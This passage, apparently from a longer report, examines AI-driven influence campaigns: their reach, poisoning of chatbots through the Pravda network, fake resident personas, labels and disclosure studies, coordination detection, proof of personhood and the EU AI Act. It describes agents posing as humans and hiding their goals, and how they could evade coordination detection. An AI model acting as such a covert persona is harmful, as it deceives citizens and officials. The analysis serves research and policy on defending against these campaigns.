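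Generative AI may not improve the quality of influence campaigns. Researchers had expected it to make campaigns more sophisticated, but Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), in *Cheap Tricks*, a study for the network analysis company Graphika, found greater speed and scale instead. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied a Russia-linked propaganda site that had adopted generative AI. Schroeder and colleagues cite this study as evidence that such tools can increase output without making propaganda less credible. On that reading, an operator can publish more articles of about the same quality for the same money.

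Producing more articles helps a campaign only if people read them, and the campaign still has to pay to reach readers. Saving on writing makes little difference to a network of fake news sites that almost nobody visits.

The trade-off between reach and effect is easier to see in an illustration. Its reach figures are invented, and its effects are the 1 and 21 percentage points that Velez and colleagues found for covert arguments and an open conversation. In a population of a million people, 10% read a post that moves its readers by 1 point. The number who change sides is

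$$1{,}000{,}000\times0.10\times0.01=1{,}000.$$

If 0.1% instead hold a conversation that moves them by 21 points, the number is

$$1{,}000{,}000\times0.001\times0.21=210.$$

The post changes more minds because it reaches a hundred times as many people, although its effect on each is 21 times smaller. Conversations with more than about 4,800 people, or 0.48% of the population, would outdo it. Huxiu cites a count in which 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI. At that rate, about 9,100 people in this population would talk to one, and 1,900 of them would change sides. But the operator would have to show the invitation to the whole population to get those conversations.

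A 10% readership is also a generous assumption. If the post got 2,000 readers, about as many as the Telegram post had views, 20 people would change sides. Total views can also be misleading, because a few people may account for most of them. If a campaign got a million views among a million people, and the views were as concentrated as in 2016, 10,000 people would see its posts 70 times each and the other 990,000 would see them about 0.3 times on average.

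The 1,000 people in the first case are 0.1% of the population. If all of them move from one side to the other, the gap between the sides changes by 0.2 percentage points, which could decide only a very close vote. Some would switch back before voting day, and a rival campaign with the same reach could cancel the gain.

An effect this small would be almost impossible to find in opinion polls. Detecting a change of 0.1 percentage points between two polls with 80% power would take about 3.9 million respondents per poll, nearly four times the population. The lack of evidence that opinion has changed is strong evidence against claims that campaigns have transformed public opinion, but it can't rule out the small shifts that experiments would lead us to expect.

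A platform could measure a campaign's effect much better than a poll can by hiding the campaign's posts from a random half of the users who would have seen them, then surveying both halves. To detect a one-point effect on readers, it would need about 39,000 answers from each half. But a platform that has identified a covert campaign has good reason to remove it at once, and outside researchers can't run such an experiment without the platform's help. DiResta (2026), in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, observes that researchers are losing access to data, which makes even simple claims about bots harder to check.

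Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, reported in mid-October that the three countries were using AI tools to plan large campaigns abroad. Officials and researchers feared that the three countries would use the same tactics against the American elections in November 2026, but it wasn't clear that they were doing so.

### Reaching people through chatbots

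People usually read the answers to their own questions, so an operator may be able to get around the shortage of attention by reaching them through a chatbot. Schroeder and colleagues warn that swarms could flood the web with fabricated discussion, which developers would then use to train new models. They point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of sites that few people visit. They infer that these sites are meant mainly for the software that collects text for language models.

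The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) gives some evidence that such material reaches users. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their 128 answers. The study chose subjects with little mainstream coverage, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary questions. The models also searched the web for their answers, so the result shows that they repeat what they find, whereas Schroeder and colleagues warn about false claims that models learn during training.

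The material can also concern a well-known person. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Jessica Brandt describes a video that appeared on 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas. The video, probably AI-generated and linked to Russia, falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its falsehoods. A voter who doubted the video and asked one of these tools about it might have become more convinced that it was true. It is unknown how many voters asked, or what they believed afterwards.

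### Harms that need no change of opinion

Some campaigns may succeed without persuading anyone. In an interview published as *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University discuss Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that plants invented stories. Linvill and Warren studied 11 stories about the supposed extravagance of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, including one that claimed his wife had bought a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. The campaign paid influencers to bring each story into communities that were likely to believe it and pass it on.

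Each story contained a word that people had almost never used in connection with Zelenskyy, so the researchers could measure the share of X posts mentioning him that also contained that word. In the week after a story appeared, that share averaged about 8%. It had been close to zero before, which is strong evidence that the campaign started the discussion.

The share of posts containing "Cartier" isn't evidence that people believed the jewellery story, because posts that mock or debunk it also contain the word. The share also doesn't show whether these posts replaced other discussion of Zelenskyy or added to it. But Linvill thinks the campaign aims to change what people talk about rather than what they think, and for that purpose an angry rebuttal may work almost as well as an endorsement. The result also shows how much a campaign can achieve with influencers, not whether agents could do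 the same without them.

Agents' comments can mislead politicians about what the public wants. Suppose 40 residents comment regularly on the bus lane, and 16 of them support it. A councillor who reads the group sees 40% support. Once the operator's 12 accounts also comment in favour, she sees 28 supporters among 52 commenters, or 54%. No resident has changed their mind, but the councillor may now vote for the lane because she thinks most people want it.

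Several of the campaigns in Anthropic's cases seem to have been meant to influence officials. The Kenyan posts praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and their author wanted them to look like the spontaneous views of ordinary people. The campaign linked to the United Arab Emirates prepared testimony for the United Nations Human Rights Council that would appear to come from independent witnesses. Anthropic describes such testimony as delivered in its overview, but says in its account of the case that it can't confirm that any reached its intended audience. An operator who targets officials needs to deceive far fewer people than one who tries to sway a whole electorate.

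The shortage of attention protects people even less from harassment, because they tend to read what others write about them. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to send politicians, journalists and dissidents floods of abuse that look spontaneous and adapt to the replies. Victims might leave public life before anyone could tell the agents from genuine critics. The scale they describe is still a forecast, but there is already evidence of intent. Anthropic found a China-based operator planning to use networks of bots and mass complaints against journalists in the Uyghur diaspora. It also found that the Malaysian platform had produced invented allegations against an opposition politician.

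Fake accounts also make people suspicious of real ones. In October 2026, a claim spread online that Ukrainian strikes on data centres belonging to Yandex, the Russian technology company, had silenced Russian bots supporting the German party AfD, the American MAGA movement and Reform UK. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* found no notable decline in activity, and DiResta concludes that the evidence doesn't support the claim. The accounts could still be bots, since bots can run on computers elsewhere. But people who shared the claim were ready, on very little evidence, to dismiss a large body of political opinion as the work of Russian bots.

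Schroeder and colleagues expect such suspicion to push some people into private groups, which can be more civil and offer more context but may expose members to less disagreement. Other users may rely more on celebrities and accounts with many followers, which would leave ordinary people with less of a voice. More people might also return to professional journalism, which Schroeder and colleagues would welcome.

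An operator may even welcome exposure, because news of a fake network can spread as much doubt as the network itself. In the bus lane example, exposure would probably hurt the operator's own side. If the town learned that Dana Reed doesn't exist, the 16 real supporters would have to convince their neighbours that they are real people. The shopkeepers could therefore gain by creating a few easily detected fake supporters of the lane and waiting for someone to expose them.

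## Labels, detection and opposing arguments

Countermeasures can act at different points between Dana Reed's post and its effect on the town's opinion. A platform that finds and removes the account stops people from seeing its posts. A label leaves the post in the feed but is meant to change how readers judge it, as is a shopkeeper's reply arguing against it.

### An AI label on the message

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested messages that GPT-4o wrote in favour of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Each of 1,601 Americans read one message. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

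Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The AI label made a difference of 0.1 points compared with no label (95% interval −1.7 to 2.0), so it probably removed less than a fifth of the shift. It also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. About 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief can't explain the result. Older readers were a partial exception, responding less well to messages with the AI label than to those with the human one.

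Other studies have found that labels lower people's opinion of a text. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found that a label lowered the perceived accuracy of a news article about a proposed policy, though it had few wider effects. Readers can rate a text lower and still move towards its conclusion. But the two studies that measured perceived accuracy had conflicting results, perhaps because Gallegos and colleagues called their AI an expert, which a platform's label would not do.

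A label may have little effect on an argument whose facts readers can check for themselves, such as the eleven minutes. Gallegos and colleagues expect labels to reduce persuasion more when messages sound personal and human, such as the story about Dana's two small children. Labelling all twelve of the operator's accounts would also reveal that the supporters are not residents. That might weaken the apparent consensus even if each argument remained as persuasive as before, but these experiments tested labels on single messages whose authors had not claimed to be the readers' neighbours.

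### Disclosing the purpose

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared an AI label with a fuller disclosure. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no disclosure, another saw a prominent AI label, and a third saw the label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

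| Disclosure | Rise in support (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, purpose and instructions | 6.3 |

The label gave people little new information, because at least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI. Dana's readers don't know they are dealing with an AI, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say their results don't settle whether labels are useful in feeds. People who saw the instructions argued back more and found the campaign's methods less acceptable.

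Even a vague warning may help people resist persuasion by language models. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some of whom were told that language models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present only one side. The warning reduced the change in attitudes by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). Telling people which side the model would take made no detectable difference.

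The 48% figure depends on how the results are combined. When Orchinik and Rand pooled them in points, the warning reduced the shift by 2.1 points, about a quarter of the average shift of 8.4 points without a warning, although the two calculations weight the experiments differently. General trust in AI did not fall significantly. The experiments don't show whether the warning would also make people resist accurate, helpful arguments.

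An operator who wants Dana to pass for a resident will not label her posts or publish her instructions. A platform could still show everyone the general warning without knowing which accounts are agents. But readers might soon stop noticing it, and the experiments tested it only immediately before a conversation with a chatbot.

### Judging a text and finding coordination

A platform has to find covert agents before it can label or remove them. Readers are unlikely to spot them, if the Zurich researchers are right that no member of r/ChangeMyView raised concerns that AI had written the researchers' comments.

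One approach is to judge each text separately. OpenAI withdrew an early detector of machine-written text in 2023. In the company's tests, the detector had caught 26% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. At those rates, if it checked one comment from each of the 52 regular commenters in the town's group, it would flag about three of the twelve agents and four of the forty residents.

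Even if a much better detector caught all twelve agents in the whole group of 4,000 members and wrongly flagged only 1% of real people, it would flag 40 residents, more than three quarters of all flagged accounts. Some of these residents would lose their say in the debate, and their neighbours might take them for frauds. Schroeder and colleagues also warn that people could discredit opponents by falsely accusing them of being bots.

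Machine-written text is the wrong target for labels and detection. They could flag a resident who struggles with written English and uses a model to express her own view, and they would miss a paid campaigner who runs five false accounts but types every word himself.

The alternative is to look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. Suppose the group has 200 discussions in a year, and two members each comment in 20 of them. If they choose independently, they will share two discussions on average, and the chance that they share 15 or more is about one in 70 trillion. The group contains only about eight million pairs of members, so an overlap that large would almost certainly not be a coincidence.

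Accounts that look coordinated could easily belong to two friends who both campaign for better buses. Real supporters also organise, and they often arrive in bursts. Schroeder and colleagues recognise this difficulty but prefer detecting coordination because it doesn't require platforms to decide which opinions are true. They recommend continuous monitoring with public audits, and optional "AI shields" that would let users hide or down-rank suspicious posts. Operators could attack these tools by having their agents report genuine opponents as bots.

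Agents can also learn to avoid the patterns used to detect coordination, but doing so may remove much of the apparent consensus. If the twelve accounts spread their 20 comments over the year's discussions as independent members would, any discussion that one of them joins will contain only about one other on average. A reader would then see about two supporters agreeing rather than twelve.

We know less about how well detection works on real platforms. Reddit hid 62% of the Zurich team's accounts, but we can't tell from that figure how many real members the same systems hid. An error rate for detecting a network is of little use unless we also know how often the system hides real members.

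### Proof of personhood

*Proof of personhood* is meant to stop one person from opening twelve accounts, whereas detection is meant to find the operator's twelve accounts after they have joined. Each account needs a credential, and an issuer gives each living person only one, perhaps after checking a passport or scanning an iris. In the more careful designs, cryptography lets a member prove that she holds a valid credential without revealing her name, and gives her a different pseudonym on every site so that sites can't link her accounts.

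A credential shows that a person obtained it, but not that the same person writes the posts, so the operator could rent credentials from others. If each cost £20 a month, twelve would cost £240, which a determined campaigner could afford, while a thousand would cost £20,000. The system would therefore do more against large networks than against Dana's operator, and it wouldn't weaken an argument posted from a single account.

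The first privacy objection is that the issuer has to collect identity documents or biometric data, even if platforms never see them. Thieves could steal these records or a government could demand them, and people can't replace an iris after a leak. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered the iris-scanning project Worldcoin, now called World, to stop collecting data there. People without documents might lose access to public debate. Others with some of the best reasons to post under a false name, such as dissidents or victims of abuse, might stay silent because they don't trust the promise of anonymity.

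### Answering the argument

A rebuttal works even if nobody knows who wrote the post. In survey experiments by the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman, opposing arguments of similar strength tended to cancel out when people read them together. When the arguments arrived days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. This could favour an agent, because it can always post again the evening before a vote.

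Corrections can also work after people have been persuaded, as they did in the experiments by Costello and colleagues, but only for people who see them. If a shopkeeper's reply cancels the five-point shift for 40 of Dana's 120 readers, but the other 80 have already left the page, two thirds of the total shift remains.

A bot could supply opposing arguments openly. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) tested one called ArgumentBot. The bot had a list of arguments for and against using AI in healthcare, compiled from the answers of 66 experts. Groups of four or five people discussed the topic in a chatroom for ten minutes. After two, five and eight minutes, the bot compared the conversation with its list, picked a missing argument at random and asked whether the group had considered it.

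In the first experiment, with 1,786 people, groups without the bot made 14.7 distinct arguments on average and groups with it made 16.2. The second experiment had 2,611 people and added AI labels:

| Name shown for the bot | Distinct arguments per group |
|---|---|
| No bot | 15.4 |
| Alex | 16.2 |
| Alex (AI Participant) | 16.4 |
| Alex (AI Moderator) | 16.6 |
| Alex (Moderator) | 17.4 |

The AI label made no significant difference in either role. In the second experiment, however, the bot significantly increased the number of arguments per person only when it appeared as a moderator, with or without the label. People may have responded more to its authority than to its being an AI.

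The gain is modest, because the bot itself added up to three arguments, and a person who used one of them was counted as having made it. In most versions of the second experiment, the bot also made people feel that the discussion represented their own and other views less well. Vuk and colleagues did not treat change of stance as a main outcome, so the wider discussion is not evidence that anyone became harder to persuade.

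Evidence on what happens to rebuttals in a network comes mostly from models and simulations, where a rival persuader often pulls the average opinion back from the first persuader's position. An experiment on people would have to add a rebuttal to some groups and not to others, and also survey members who saw neither the original claim nor the rebuttal. It could show whether people pass on the rebuttal as readily as the original claim.

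Schroeder and colleagues consider letting clearly labelled defensive agents post counter-messages, but call this perhaps the most perilous of their proposals, because a government could use such agents to suppress dissent. They also doubt that honest agents would win against malicious ones, because platforms often reward outrage and honest agents can't invent sympathetic witnesses.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

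The European Union has both a ban on harmful manipulation and a set of disclosure duties. The *provider* of an AI system is, roughly, whoever develops it and puts it on the market or into service. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority. As of December 2026, all of the following rules apply:

| Rule | Who must comply | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| No significantly harmful manipulation or deception | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 |
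| Inform people that they are interacting with AI | Providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI output so that software can detect it | Providers | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |

A July 2026 amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), an alert from the law firm Goodwin, explains that the amendment did not change the substance of the disclosure duties.

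The AI Act's ban on manipulation is narrow. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that it covers only systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and the distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

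If the town were in the EU, Dana's false identity might count as a deceptive technique. But a shift of a few points in support for a bus lane would hardly count as significant harm, so the ban probably wouldn't apply. Her account also doesn't fit the Commission's description of lawful persuasion, which requires openness about the system's objectives as well as accurate information.

The disclosure duties fit the case better. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list "AI bots on social networks" among the systems that must identify themselves. An agent must also disclose whom it acts for. The guidelines are not binding, but under their interpretation, an agent that answers comments as Dana Reed breaks the rules if its provider did not design it to identify itself.

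The duties do not cover every case. If the operator copies text from a chatbot and posts it himself, readers are not interacting directly with an AI system. A resident who does this purely as a private hobby has no duty to label the text. A publisher is also exempt from labelling if its staff have properly reviewed the text, including its facts, and it takes editorial responsibility for it. A platform that only hosts posts is not a deployer, although the European Commission encourages it to preserve any labels and marks. Researchers can be exempt when they develop a system solely for science, but ethical standards and data protection law still apply.

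Under the EU AI Act, an operator who builds an agent on a freely available model can become the agent's provider and so be responsible for making it identify itself, which means the Act relies on people who want to stay hidden to comply. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but national authorities have to identify an operator before they can fine it, and they may be unable to enforce a fine against a foreign state's covert network.

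Even full compliance might do little to reduce persuasion, because the Act requires the kind of label that had no detectable effect in the chatbot experiment. It doesn't require agents to disclose their instructions, although that disclosure halved the shift. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest following the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisements to name their sponsors. They add that regulators would need to audit disclosures of purpose, since deployers could lie.

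### Platforms and developers

The EU's Digital Services Act separately requires very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from deliberate manipulation and automated use of their services. Platforms also have their own rules. Meta bans networks of fake accounts that mislead people about who is behind them, regardless of whether people or programs write the posts. In 2025, X's developer policy required automated accounts to show what they were and who was responsible for them.

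Enforcement can discourage accounts from admitting they are bots. Logé and Ghori suspected that YouTube removed some of their account's comments partly because the account admitted to being a bot. Schroeder and colleagues also point to a financial problem, since false accounts can inflate the engagement figures that platforms' income depends on. They propose that app stores and advertising markets could drop platforms that fail to comply.

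In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of dangerous capabilities it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, and said it would address the risk through rules on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. But in September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, also asks signatories to assess harmful manipulation as a systemic risk of their most capable models.

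Tests before release can measure how much a model changes a volunteer's views, but not how many people a future operator will reach with it. Developers learn more about reach by investigating their own users, and they can close the accounts of any who run campaigns, as Anthropic has done. They cannot cut off an operator who runs a downloaded model on his own computers, an option open to the groups behind the campaigns exposed in September 2026.
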